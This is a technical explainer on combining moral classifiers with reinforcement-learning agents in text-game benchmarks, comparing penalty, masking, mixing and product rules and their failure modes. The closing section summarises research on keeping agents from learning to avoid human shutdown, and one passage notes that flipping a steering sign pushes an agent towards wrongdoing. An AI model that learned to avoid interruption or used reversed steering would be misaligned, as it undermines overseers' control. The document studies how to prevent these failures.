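A classifier's score usually lies between 0 and 1, so a designer who wants to ban wrong actions has to choose a threshold τ, the score at which an action counts as wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues chose τ so that the classifier would flag 10% of the harmless actions in their walkthrough data, which gave τ = 0.39. Fixing the false-alarm rate let them compare different moral models on equal terms. Choosing τ this way required the games' annotations, which they otherwise reserve for evaluation, although tuning a single number leaves little room for overfitting.

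A false alarm takes an acceptable action away from the agent, and the cost is whatever reward it loses by taking the next best one. A miss lets a wrong action through. If P is the probability that an action is wrong, flagging it is worthwhile when

P × (cost of a miss) > (1 − P) × (cost of a false alarm)

With a miss 20 times as costly as a false alarm, the designer should flag anything with a probability above 1/21, or about 5%.

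The score may not be that probability. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of wrong and harmless examples, its scores will be too high for a game in which wrong choices are rare. With one wrong choice for every 200 harmless ones, the designer has to divide the odds by 200. A score of 0.5 means even odds in the training data but odds of only 1 to 200 in the game, so using 0.5 as the threshold treats a miss as 200 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is only 20 times as bad, the odds in the training data must exceed 10 to 1, which puts τ at about 0.91. This correction assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities for the balanced data, so the result is worth checking on a sample with the game's natural mix of choices.

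A lower threshold isn't always the more cautious one. Suppose a classifier gives stealing a score of 0.7 and asking a score of 0.45:

| τ | Flagged at B | What the agent does at B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | stealing and asking | steals |
| 0.5 | stealing | asks |
| 0.8 | nothing | steals |

At τ = 0.39, the agent wrongly penalizes asking as well as stealing. Because it subtracts the same penalty from both actions, stealing is still ahead by 8 and the penalty doesn't prevent it.

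This weakens the argument that false positives only make an agent cautious. How much a false positive matters depends on the number of alternatives. In a scene with ten harmless choices and an 11% false-alarm rate, the classifier flags at least one of them about 69% of the time (if its errors are independent), but the agent can take another. In a scene with one wrong choice and one harmless one, it flags the only acceptable option 11% of the time. Mujtaba and colleagues compare scores across the available choices instead of using a fixed threshold, so an error that raises every score equally has no effect. A false alarm on one choice still makes the agent less likely to take it.

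### When every option is wrong

Mujtaba and colleagues found scenes in MACHIAVELLI where every available action involves a violation. A score that is only 0 or 1 can't distinguish between these actions, even when it is correct for each one, so the agent picks whichever brings the most reward.

Severity grades can distinguish the available actions. Hendrycks and colleagues graded harm to others from 1 to 3, with killing a person graded 3, theft or injury 2, and trespassing or lying 1. A failed attempt scores one grade lower than the completed act, but never below 1.

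Suppose a designer considers both actions at B wrong and grades stealing 2 and asking (as a form of begging) 1. With a penalty of 10 per unit of moral score, stealing comes to 10 − 20 = −10 and asking to 2 − 10 = −8, so the agent asks. Had both scored 1, it would have stolen. The grades only rank the wrongs, so a designer still has to decide how much worse one is than another. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that someone might weigh murder 100 times as heavily as theft.

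It is less clear whether people can grade severity consistently. When two annotators independently labelled 42 scenarios from three of the games, they agreed on the broad category every time and on the exact grade 95% of the time. Sagar still dropped the grades, because earlier researchers had found such grades inconsistent and dependent on the annotator. The test was small, and both annotators worked from the same list of examples, so the result probably overstates how well other people would agree.

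### Five labels instead of one

A single score doesn't record why an action is wrong. Moral Foundations Theory, from social psychology, divides moral concerns into five pairs: care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion, and sanctity/degradation. With a label for each pair, a designer can reweight the pairs without rescoring every action.

Șerbănescu (2023), in *Balancing Multidimensional Morality and Progression*, tried to produce such labels automatically. A BERT classifier recognised almost none of the game actions as moral or immoral and could assign only one foundation to each text. MoralStrength, which relies on a dictionary of morally loaded words, did slightly better but still missed too much. Her research group ended up labelling one game, *Suspect*, by hand, scoring each action from −3 to 3 on every foundation and resolving disagreements through discussion.

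Sagar used a larger language model, Qwen3-14B, to label actions in five games. The model received the text around each event that Hendrycks and colleagues had annotated, along with their description of it. For each moral foundation, it returned −1 for a violation, 1 for an action that upholds it, and 0 if it didn't apply. Sagar ran the process three times with different random seeds and took a majority vote. The agent could then look up the labels during play. The method misses any wrong that the original annotators overlooked, and a game without annotations would have to be annotated first.

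The three runs agreed closely. Sagar measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and handles rare labels better than most. The average was 0.847 for harm and at least 0.925 for everything else. Agreement between runs of one model shows that its answers are stable, but voting can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

Sagar then checked a random sample of 150 judgements and agreed completely with 106, or 70.7%. Another 15 were partly right, and 29, or 19.3%, were entirely wrong. With a sample of this size, the true rate of entirely wrong judgements could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 26%, and a second rater might have classified some judgements differently.

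Some of the model's errors followed a pattern. It was inconsistent about harm to animals and objects, and when guards hurt the player, it sometimes credited the player with respect for authority. In *Enchanter*, it labelled the game's warnings about dangerous places as care. Because Sagar's score subtracts virtues from vices, an agent earns moral credit for walking towards danger and triggering the warning.

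Of the 767 labels across the five games, 487 were for harm and only one was for sanctity, so these games can't show much about how an agent handles the rarer foundations.

Sagar's basic version combines the five labels into one score by giving each foundation a weight of 0.2. The score therefore depends on how many kinds of wrong an action involves, not on how severe they are, so it can rank a lesser wrong above a greater one. For example, a murder labelled only as harm scores 0.2, while a theft labelled as both harm and cheating scores 0.4.

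### Whose morality the score represents

Every source of scores reflects somebody's judgement. The ETHICS labels come from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) used the dataset with a prompt about whether "a normal (American) person" would find an action acceptable, following the wording of Rodionov and colleagues. This makes the standard explicit, which helps a model match the labels but doesn't reduce their American bias.

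Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues answer that they left out divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and that people mostly agree on the rest. They also cover several ethical theories, because people support different ones and choosing one would be arbitrary. They acknowledge that covering other languages and countries is future work. Leaving out divisive cases makes the labels more reliable, but when an agent meets such a case, the score it receives is based on little relevant training.

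The game annotations mark an event if it is significant under at least one of five moral traditions, including utilitarianism and virtue ethics. This makes the labels inclusive, but they also flag some actions that many people would accept. The designers say their labels are not absolute moral judgements, welcome work on other norms, and strongly discourage using the framework in deployed systems.

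Sagar lets the user set the weights. He took three profiles from a study of American liberals, moderates and conservatives. If stealing counts as harm and cheating, it scores 0.262 + 0.273 = 0.535 under the liberal profile and 0.195 + 0.198 = 0.393 under the conservative one. Sagar warns that the profiles may not suit other cultures and that language models tend towards Western values. Changing the weights can't correct for the models' tendency, because the weight on loyalty has no effect if the model fails to classify an act as a betrayal.

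A scorer may also treat people differently depending on who they are. Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether models would affirm human rights for 213 social identities, using statements such as "women have the right to equal pay". Pretrained models failed in 11.97% of cases and chat models in 9.85%, while labels from the researchers' own method failed in 4.1%. Errors were less common when the statements used "should have" instead of "have", so some of them may be answers about how the world is rather than how it should be. If an agent relies on such a model, the remaining errors could give the same theft a different score depending on the victim.

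## Combining the moral score with learned values to choose an action

At B, the agent has a learned value of 10 for stealing and 2 for asking, and a moral score for each action. It still needs a rule for choosing an action from these four numbers. Researchers have proposed several. Under one rule the agent never steals at B, under another it steals half the time, and under a third it steals almost nine times in ten.

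### Subtracting a penalty

Hendrycks and colleagues lower the value of every flagged action by a fixed amount:

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − λ · 1[m(s,a) > τ]

The last factor equals 1 if the moral score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. At B, only stealing exceeds the threshold, so its value drops from 10 to 10 − λ, while the other value remains 2.

| λ | Q′(B,steal) | Q′(B,ask) | Highest shaped value |
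|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | steal |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | steal |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | tie |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | ask |

The penalty prevents the theft only if λ exceeds 8, the gap between the two task values. With λ = 5, the agent steals whenever theft is worth over 5 more than the best acceptable action. A designer may want a large enough task reward to outweigh a minor wrong, but has to set the penalty in the units of that reward and be able to defend the number.

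Hendrycks and colleagues used a weight of 10 in all their experiments and describe it as large enough to be effectively a ban. It is large enough at B, but a sufficiently valuable theft would outweigh it, just as it would outweigh a fixed reward penalty.

The gap can also widen during training. Suppose λ is 6, the step size is 0.5, the value of asking has settled at 2, and the agent sometimes steals while exploring. After two thefts, the value of stealing is 7.5 and the gap is 5.5. This is still below λ, so the agent steals only when exploring, and a test at this point would find nothing wrong. The third theft raises the value to 8.75 and the gap to 6.75, and from then on the agent steals even when it isn't exploring.

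If every reward lies between 0 and R, no return can exceed R/(1 − γ), so the gap between two task values can't exceed it either. With rewards up to 10 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 100, and a λ above 100 bans flagged actions in any such environment. A network's estimates can exceed the limit, though, so a designer who relies on subtraction should log the largest gap between the values of the best flagged and best unflagged actions, and check it against λ after each round of training.

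All of this assumes that the agent takes the action with the highest shaped value. Hendrycks and colleagues built on an existing text-game agent called CALM, which draws its action at random instead, with probabilities proportional to e raised to the power of each value. This conversion from values to probabilities is the softmax. With λ = 10, the shaped values at B are 0 and 2, and an agent that samples this way still steals with probability

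e⁰ / (e⁰ + e²) = 12%

λ has to be at least 12.6 to bring that below 1%. When the task values are close together, a penalty of 10 is enough, because it divides the odds of a flagged action by about 22,000 and the small difference in task values does little to offset it.

A designer could also drop the threshold and subtract λ·m(s,a), so that a doubtful action is penalized less than a clearly wrong one. With the earlier scores of 0.7 for stealing and 0.45 for asking, the penalties differ by only 0.25λ, so λ must exceed 32 for the agent to choose asking. Small scoring errors can also change the ranking of harmless actions. If one is worth 5 with a score of 0.2 and another is worth 4.5 with a score of 0.1, setting λ to 10 reverses their order for no moral reason. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this version and blamed this kind of noise for its weaker game performance.

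The rule can cover several kinds of wrong, each with its own weight and threshold. For comparison, Mujtaba and colleagues retrained an agent of this kind that was introduced with the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. It has separate scores for immorality, harm to others' well-being and power-seeking, and the weights they list appear to be 1, 1 and 2. An action that triggered all three penalties would lose 4, which is too little to stop the agent from stealing at B. The same weights could amount to a ban in a game with smaller gaps between learned values.

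### Removing flagged actions

Masking takes the flagged actions off the list before the agent compares values:

choose the a with the highest Q(s,a) among actions with m(s,a) ≤ τ

Masking leaves asking as the only action at B, so the agent asks whether the reward for theft is 20 or 20,000. Masking has no λ to check as the values grow, and an agent that samples its actions gives the flagged ones a probability of exactly zero. As long as at least one action is unflagged, masking has the same effect as subtraction with an infinitely large λ.

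With masking, no task value is high enough to outweigh a flag. If a classifier wrongly flags the only action that makes progress, the agent is stuck there for good, whereas with a moderate λ it could still take the action if the task value were high enough. Masking therefore suits written rules and hand-made labels better than a classifier with many false alarms.

A mask also needs a rule for when it excludes every action. Programmers often implement a mask by setting the value of each flagged action to minus infinity. If every action has that value, a softmax will return an error value. A function that picks the maximum will typically return the first action in the list, so the agent's choice in the hardest moral situations will depend on the order of the list.

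### Mixing two sets of probabilities

Mujtaba and colleagues turn the moral score and the learned values into probabilities before combining them. They apply a softmax to the learned values, which gives stealing a probability of 99.97% at B.

On the moral side they use the classifier's logits, the raw outputs from which a program calculates a probability. A logit of +3 corresponds to 95% and −3 to 5%. Say the classifier for stealing returns +3 for "steal" and −3 for "ask". The designer wants less stealing, so the method flips the signs and applies a softmax across the available actions:

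P_moral(steal) = e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e³) = 0.25%

The final policy is a weighted average:

π(a) = (1 − α) P_RL(a) + α P_moral(a)

Here α is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, not the step size.

| α | Chance of stealing at B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.97% |
| 0.2 | 80.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.8 | 20.2% |
| 1 | 0.25% |

At α = 0.5 the agent steals about half the time, even though the classifier is confident and correct. A better classifier would hardly help, because the average always gives the task policy a weight of 1 − α. The chance of stealing therefore can't fall below (1 − α) P_RL(steal), which is just under 50% here. For the agent to steal in fewer than 5% of its visits, α has to exceed 0.95, and the learned values then have almost no influence.

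This rule is equivalent to drawing each action from the moral distribution with probability α and from the task distribution otherwise. Each draw uses only one of the two distributions, which is a weakness when there are more than two actions. If B also offers "leave", which is harmless and worth 0, then at α = 0.5 the agent steals half the time and splits the other half almost evenly between asking and leaving. Asking is as acceptable as leaving and worth 2 more, but the moral distribution doesn't depend on value. With either masking or subtraction at λ = 10, the agent asks every time.

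Averaging over several moral attributes weakens the rule further. Mujtaba and colleagues compute one distribution per attribute and take their mean. If the designer adds a classifier for killing, which neither stealing nor asking involves, it assigns each action a probability of 50%. The moral probability of stealing then rises from 0.25% to about 25%, so the agent steals on about a quarter of its visits even at α = 1. Most of their experiments steer one attribute at a time, so this doesn't happen. They test pairs with equal weights in an appendix and leave unequal weighting to future work.

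One advantage of mixing over subtraction is that a larger reward for stealing can do little to raise the chance of theft, because a probability can't exceed 1. If the reward doubled to 20, the chance of theft at α = 0.5 would still be 50.1%. The rule also works for agents that learn action probabilities directly and have no Q-values to subtract from. Without the sign flip, the rule pushes the agent towards stealing. Mujtaba and colleagues use this reversal to undo earlier moral training, which they defend for cases where that training had the wrong aims. Anyone with access to the setting could also use it for harmful purposes.

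If the agent took the most probable action instead of sampling, its behavior would change abruptly rather than gradually as α increased, from always stealing at α = 0.5 to always asking at α = 0.51.

### Multiplying the same probabilities

The other natural way to combine two distributions is to multiply them and rescale the result so that it adds up to 1:

π(a) ∝ P_RL(a) × P_moral(a)

With the numbers at B, multiplication is much more lenient than averaging, even though it gives an action a low probability if either source does. With multiplication, the agent steals 88% of the time.

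A softmax turns the task side's gap of 8 into odds of e⁸, or about 2,981 to 1, in favour of stealing. The moral side's odds against stealing are e⁶, or about 403 to 1. Dividing the first by the second leaves 7.4 to 1 in favour of theft, so the more lopsided distribution determines which action is more likely. If the logits were +5 and −5 instead, the moral side's odds would be about 22,000 to 1 and the agent would steal 12% of the time, while mixing would still leave it at 50%.

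Subtraction also gave 12%, because the two rules are equivalent for an agent that samples with a softmax. Subtracting λ from an action's value multiplies its odds by e^(−λ). Hendrycks and colleagues similarly describe their penalty as a prior that discourages immoral actions. A designer can strengthen the product rule by raising P_moral to a power k, which has the same role as λ. At k = 2, the probability of theft falls to 1.8%. Like λ, k should be rechecked whenever the task values grow.

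With the harmless third action, multiplication uses both the moral score and the task values better than mixing does. Under multiplication, the agent steals in 87% of visits, asks in 12% and leaves in fewer than 2%. It chooses asking over leaving by 7.4 to 1, the full ratio that the task values imply.

### Ranking by moral score first

The last rule compares moral scores first and uses task values only to break ties:

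among the actions with the lowest m(s,a), choose the one with the highest Q(s,a)

Asking scores 0 and stealing scores 1, so the agent asks. At A, both moves score 0, so the agent picks the one with the higher task value. When every score is 0 or 1, the agent makes the same choice by ranking as by masking wherever an acceptable action exists.

If the agent picks the action with the lowest moral score and uses task values only to break ties, task values will hardly ever matter with a classifier's raw scores, because these are almost never exactly equal. For example, if asking scores 0.04 and leaving scores 0.02, the agent leaves and gives up a reward of 2 over a difference that is probably noise. An agent that ignores task values this often can't do its job.

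The scores therefore need to be coarser. The designer could treat every score below τ as 0, or count all actions within, say, 0.05 of the lowest score as tied, which lets the agent ask. Either way, the designer again has to choose a number, but it is in units of moral score and doesn't change when the rewards do.

### Where these rules come from

Most of these rules grew out of attempts to speed up learning with help from people, with no moral aim. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, started from a trained model Ĥ(s,a) that predicts how much a human trainer would approve of an action. They tried eight ways to combine it with a learner. In one of them the agent picks the action with the highest

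Q(s,a) + weight × Ĥ(s,a)

and the added term plays no part when the agent updates Q. With a minus sign and a moral score in place of Ĥ, this is the subtraction rule. In another, the agent takes the action that Ĥ rates highest with a set probability and otherwise chooses as usual, which is the coin toss behind mixing.

The task was to drive an underpowered car up a hill by rocking back and forth. Knox and Stone used two models of human approval, one from a middling trainer and one from the best of 19 trainers. When the learner started from pessimistic values, it collected the most reward over the full run with the added-term method and the second most with the coin toss, whichever model it used.

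Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, named the two methods action biasing and control sharing. They repeated the car experiment, added a second task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, and compared four methods over a range of weights. Action biasing and control sharing again did best. Methods worked better the more directly they influenced the choice of action, and worse the more they influenced the update of Q.

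That result favours policy shaping, but it only partly applies to ethics. In these experiments the human's approval was advice about how to earn the task reward, and Knox and Stone judged every method by that reward. They also wanted the advice to fade so that the agent could outperform its trainer, and in the 2010 experiments they reduced its weight by 2% after every episode. A moral penalty that starts at 10 and shrinks at that rate falls below 8 after twelve episodes, and the agent at B goes back to stealing. Anyone who adapts existing action-biasing code for a moral score has to remove the decay.

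The name comes from Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*. They objected that earlier methods turned "right" and "wrong" into rewards of arbitrary size. Their own method, Advise, treats each label as evidence about which action is best. Suppose a trainer's labels are correct with probability C, and an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is a good one is then

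C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

For C = 0.8 and two "wrong" labels, this is 1/17, or about 6%. A second formula takes the labels on the other actions into account, on the assumption that each state has one best action. It gives the feedback policy π_F, which Advise combines with the learner's own policy π_R:

π ∝ π_R × π_F

Griffith and colleagues therefore multiply the action probabilities from the two sources. Mujtaba and colleagues cite them for "policy interpolation", but describe it as a convex combination (a weighted average). That is closer to control sharing, a rival method that Griffith and colleagues tested and criticised because the agent can't use both sources of information at the same moment. The example at B with three actions shows the same weakness. The rule of Hendrycks and colleagues has the formula of action biasing, but with softmax sampling it amounts to a product, so the name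 fits it better than it fits the weighted average.

Griffith and colleagues justify multiplication as the optimal way to combine independent evidence about a single question: which action is best for the task. Task values and moral scores are evidence about different questions. The fact that stealing earns the most reward is not evidence that it is acceptable, so the proof doesn't justify letting odds of 2,981 to 1 from the task values outweigh odds of 403 to 1 from the moral scores. A designer can still multiply them, but as a choice about how to trade reward against wrongdoing.

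Advise's learner also tracks how uncertain each value is, and π_R is the probability that an action is truly the best for the task. In a world as simple as B, π_R approaches 100% for stealing as experience accumulates, so no finite number of "wrong" labels can keep the product low indefinitely. This is suitable if the labels are meant as advice, but not if they are meant as a ban.

### What the choice of weight depends on

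Griffith and colleagues also tested how sensitive action biasing is to its weight, using small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. A program simulated the trainer so they could control how often labels arrived and how often they were wrong. In Pac-Man, a large weight helped when labels came half the time and were 80% reliable. When the labels were only 55% reliable, the same weight made the agent perform far worse than it did with no feedback, and the best weight was zero.

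They then enlarged Frogger to a grid with more than 33,000 states and kept the settings from the small version. Action biasing and control sharing now made almost no difference, partly because the decay was too fast for a task that takes longer to learn. A permanent moral penalty avoids that problem, but the result is still a reason not to copy a weight from one environment to another.

Choosing λ and choosing α require different kinds of evidence. If λ is meant to ban wrongs, the designer needs to know the largest gap in task values, and a λ large enough to enforce the classifier's correct flags also enforces its mistakes. If λ is meant to let enough reward outweigh a wrong, the designer needs to decide how much is enough. Neither helps much in choosing α, which sets roughly how often the agent defers to the moral score, whatever is at stake. Under mixing at α = 0.8, the agent commits a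 petty theft and a murder about equally often if the classifier is sure that both are wrong and each clearly has the highest task value in its situation. Mujtaba and colleagues leave the best α open and expect it to vary between applications.

### Random moves that skip the filter

Any of these rules fails if another part of the program can choose an action without applying it. The usual cause is exploration. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 acts at random on a tenth of its steps. If the program draws these random actions from the full list, half of them at B are thefts. The agent then steals on 5% of its visits to B, or about 500 times in 10,000 training visits, even if the rule blocks every theft it checks.

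The fix is to apply the filter first and explore afterwards:

1. Score every available action.
2. Remove the flagged ones, unless that would leave nothing.
3. With probability ε, pick at random from what remains.
4. Otherwise, pick the remaining action with the highest task value.

With this order the agent never steals at B, in training or afterwards.

CALM has a less obvious gap. Text games give a stock reply to commands they can't interpret. When CALM detects this reply, it tries other commands from its list until one works or the list runs out. The original program picks these replacements at random and ignores the Q-values, so a penalty on those values doesn't affect the choice. Hendrycks and colleagues changed the program to pick the replacement with the highest Q-value, because this helped the agent learn. The change closes the gap only if the program uses the shaped values to pick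 replacements. Using the unshaped values would be worse than choosing at random, since an agent at B whose first command failed would steal next.

Even the shaped values don't help if the game rejects every harmless command, because the loop continues down the list until it reaches a flagged one.

### When every action is flagged

An equal penalty on both actions at B cancels out, as in the low-threshold example. The other rules fail differently. In the table, a flagged action has a logit of +3 and an unflagged one has a logit of −3, and the agent samples its action only under the mixing and multiplying rules.

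| Rule | Steals if only stealing is flagged | Steals if both are flagged equally |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, λ = 10 | never | always |
| Masking | never | no action left |
| Mixing, α = 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| Multiplying | 88% | 99.97% |
| Ranking | never | always |

Severity grades can help when the moral score is subtracted from learned values or used to rank actions, but masking needs an explicit fallback for when every action is masked. The agent could take the action with the lowest raw score, stop and ask a person, or use a default action checked in advance. The one fallback to avoid is lifting the mask, because the agent would then steal.

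How often the agent has no acceptable option depends partly on who draws up the list of actions. Hendrycks and colleagues tested an agent with perfect moral labels and attribute its few remaining immoral acts to situations that the underlying agent could not avoid. Softmax sampling may also account for some of them. The agent chooses only among commands that a language model proposes, so a harmless command may exist but not be on the list. Adding "wait" to every list would often give the filter a command it could pass. In MACHIAVELLI, the choices are fixed. Mujtaba and colleagues built a viewer that shows an agent's path through a game and the options at each step. A designer can use it to find scenes without an acceptable option and decide what should happen there.

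### A moral module beside the learner

All five rules compare the actions available at one step, and they work best for prohibitions. They work less well for duties such as rescuing someone who is drowning, where waiting does harm. A rescue takes many steps, none of which looks right or wrong on its own. A filter could force one only by flagging every action that doesn't lead towards it, and that would require a scorer that can work out the route.

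*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a master's thesis at Saarland University, handles the two kinds of duty with separate components. In its test scenario, an agent delivers a package across a narrow bridge. People may be standing on the bridge, and the agent could push them into the river by colliding with them. People may also fall in and drown unless the agent saves them.

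An ethics module works alongside the learner and starts from facts instead of a moral score. Its reasoning unit holds default rules, each linking a morally relevant fact to an obligation. For example, the agent has a reason not to push someone who is on the bridge and a reason to rescue someone who is in the water. The rules have exceptions, and a priority order determines what the agent should do when it can't meet two obligations at once.

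The unit then activates a component suited to the obligation. For a prohibition, this can be a shield, a safe reinforcement learning method that blocks actions that would break a constraint, much as masking does. For a rescue, a deep reinforcement learning network trained for rescues takes over, and the agent pauses the delivery until the rescue is done.

At B, the goods belong to someone else, which would produce an obligation not to take them, so the shield would remove stealing from the list of actions. If a second rule with higher priority required feeding a starving person, it could override the ban. Unlike a classifier, which might reach the same verdicts, this method lets anyone read which fact led to which obligation.

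The agent learns its rules from feedback. If it ignores a drowning person, a "moral judge" tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds the corresponding rule. Similar corrections teach it priorities. Dargasz envisions a group of stakeholders as the judge, but the prototype uses a simple program. The judge gives reasons about particular cases instead of a number for each action.

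If the priority order puts rescue above not pushing, the agent may knock one person off the bridge to reach another in the water. Dargasz considers this reasoning arguably sound and the action morally justifiable. Many people would disagree, particularly if the agent might fail to save either person. The thesis discusses the objection that its framework neglects consequences and their probabilities. To account for these, a designer would have to write them into the rules as further facts or bring back some of the arithmetic that the reasons were meant to replace.

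## Keeping the moral score out of the value update

An agent can avoid stealing and still learn that theft brings a reward of 10, if the moral score affects only its choice of action. The main risk in code is using the same function to choose actions and compute targets.

### The separated algorithm

This tabular agent subtracts a penalty when it chooses an action and nowhere else:

```
set Q[s][a] = 0 for every state and action

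choose(s):
    for each action a in s:
        shaped[a] = Q[s][a] − λ × (1 if m(s,a) > τ, else 0)
    with probability ε, return a random action from pool(s)
    otherwise, return the action with the highest shaped[a]

for each episode:
    s = starting state
    until s is terminal:
        a = choose(s)
        take a; observe the task reward r and the next state s2
        if s2 is terminal: best = 0
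        otherwise: best = highest Q[s2][b] over ALL actions b
        Q[s][a] = Q[s][a] + η × (r + γ × best − Q[s][a])
        s = s2
```

The function pool(s) returns the actions that exploration may pick. In a simulator, where a theft harms nobody, it can return every action. Outside a simulator, the designer will probably want it to return only unflagged actions, but the agent is guaranteed to learn the same task values whatever the value of λ only if it keeps trying every action.

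The list `shaped` has to be a new list. In NumPy, a common Python library, selecting a row of a table gives a view of the same memory, not a copy. Subtracting the penalty from that row in place also changes the table, so with λ = 20 every visit to B would lower the stored value of stealing by another 20.

The deep version uses the same choose function, with a network's outputs in place of table entries:

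```
at each step:
    a = choose(s)
    take a; observe r, s2 and the full list of actions in s2
    store (s, a, r, s2, list) in the replay buffer
    draw a random batch from the buffer
    for each (s, a, r, s2, list) in the batch:
        if s2 is terminal: y = r
        otherwise: y = r + γ × highest Q_old(s2, b) over every b in list
    adjust the weights of Q to reduce the average of (y − Q(s,a))²
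    every so often, copy the weights of Q into Q_old
```

Q_old is the target network. The buffer stores the list of next actions because a text game offers different commands in every scene, and the program later needs those commands to compute the maximum. An easy mistake is to remove flagged commands before storing the list. Stealing is then missing from the list for B, and the target for going left drops from 9 to 1.8, even though the update formula contains neither λ nor m.

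Some deep agents use double Q-learning, in which one network picks the best next action and the other supplies its value. If the programmer reuses `choose` to pick that action, the agent picks asking and the target is again 1.8. The moral classifier should also have its own weights, because if it shares layers with the value network, training it further will change the task values.

### When the shaped value enters the target

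Suppose the program uses the shaped value Q′ in the target where it should use Q:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ max_a′ Q′(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − λm(s,a), and m is 0 or 1. Once learning has settled, the bracket is zero (on average, if the world is random), so

Q(s,a) = r + γ max_a′ Q′(s′,a′)

Subtracting λm(s,a) from both sides turns the left side into Q′(s,a):

Q′(s,a) = r − λm(s,a) + γ max_a′ Q′(s′,a′)

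This is the equation for ordinary Q-learning on the reward r − λm. The designer meant to shape the policy, but the agent ranks its actions by values learned from a penalised reward, with p = λ.

The match holds at every update, not only at the end. The penalty λm(s,a) is a constant, so Q′(s,a) moves by the same amount as Q(s,a) at each step. Writing Q as Q′ + λm inside the bracket gives

r − λm(s,a) + γ max_a′ Q′(s′,a′) − Q′(s,a)

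which is the error term for the penalised reward. The only difference is the starting point. If Q starts at 0, Q′ starts at −λ for every flagged action, so the leaky agent doesn't have to steal to find out about the penalty.

| Target uses | Q(A,left) | Q(A,right) | Q(B,steal) | Q(B,ask) | Choice at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max Q, any λ | 9 | 5.4 | 10 | 2 | left |
| max Q′, λ = 5 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 10 | 2 | right |
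| max Q′, λ = 20 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 10 | 2 | right |

The 4.5 and 1.8 are the values that reward penalties of 5 and 20 would produce. Both entries at B are still correct, because the episode ends there and the target has no next state. A designer who inspects only the values of the wrong action and its alternative will therefore miss the error, which first appears one step before B.

The leaky program may even score higher on a performance test. Its agent goes right and earns a return of 5.4, while the agent with correct task values goes left, asks and gets 1.8. A designer can have good reason to restrict the target, but subtracting λ inside it is a poor way to do so. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags asking as well. With λ = 20, the best shaped value at B is 10 − 20 = −10, so Q(A,left) becomes −9. With λ = 1,000, chosen so that no reward could outweigh it, Q(A,left) becomes −891. The penalty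 should only affect the choice between actions at B, but it now appears at A as a large loss that does not exist in the task.

### What the published agents do

The main paper on policy shaping in text games leaves it unclear which target its agent uses. Hendrycks and colleagues write that with policy shaping "the Q-values become" Q′. They say the underlying agent minimises the temporal difference error, the gap between the target and the current estimate, on tuples from a replay buffer, but they give no formula for the target.

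Other passages give mixed evidence. A figure caption describes the method as moral knowledge combined with standard Q-learning, which suggests that the update is the usual one. But the paper attributes the weaker performance of unthresholded scores to noise in the learning process. The moral score leaking into the update target would produce such noise, but so would an agent that makes noisy choices and learns from the results.

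Mujtaba and colleagues describe the agent that came with the MACHIAVELLI benchmark in similar terms. They say that its moral predictions "bias Q-values during training" and give the same kind of subtraction formula, again without the target. This could mean that the predictions affect the agent's choices, its updates or both. The code for both benchmarks is public, so checking the line that computes next-state values would settle the question.

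If the target Hendrycks and colleagues used was computed from Q′, their comparison of policy shaping at λ = 10 with a reward penalty of 0.5 was in effect between two reward penalties, one twenty times the other. The difference in results may then have more to do with the size of the penalty than with where it acts. This problem doesn't arise for the agents that Mujtaba and colleagues themselves trained, because they used the moral classifiers only after training.

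### Why Q-learning tolerates a filter

When a filter makes the agent ask at B, the agent records a reward of 2 for asking. That record is accurate whatever caused the agent to ask, because the reward and the next state depend only on the state and the action. The rest of the Q-learning target is a maximum over stored values, which doesn't depend on the agent's next move. A filter therefore changes how often the agent updates each entry, but not the value the entry moves towards.

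*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses this property on a related problem, keeping an agent from learning to avoid a human who sometimes interrupts it. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot learns to treat these shutdowns as part of the task, it has more reason to stay indoors.

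"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own policy, so to the learner it looks as if the robot had decided to act differently. A moral filter can be described the same way. The paper proves that an interrupted Q-learning agent still converges to the values it would have learned without interruptions. SARSA doesn't, but a simple modification fixes this. The proof covers finite worlds in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

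It also inherits the usual conditions for Q-learning to converge, including that the agent keeps trying every action, which a ban prevents. Orseau and Armstrong note that interrupting with certainty can prevent convergence, so they let the probability of an interruption approach 1 gradually. In one of their schedules, on the nth visit to a state, the agent explores with probability c/√n and the interruption takes effect with probability 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. With k actions available, the agent then tries any particular one with probability at least cc′/(kn). Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent tries each action infinitely often.

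If this schedule is applied to the moral filter at B with both constants set to 1, the agent acts unfiltered with probability 1/√n on its nth visit. When unfiltered, it usually steals, because theft has the higher task value. This leads to about 190 thefts in the first 10,000 visits, and the chance of theft on the 10,000th visit is still about 1%. The values are guaranteed to be right only if the agent never stops stealing entirely.

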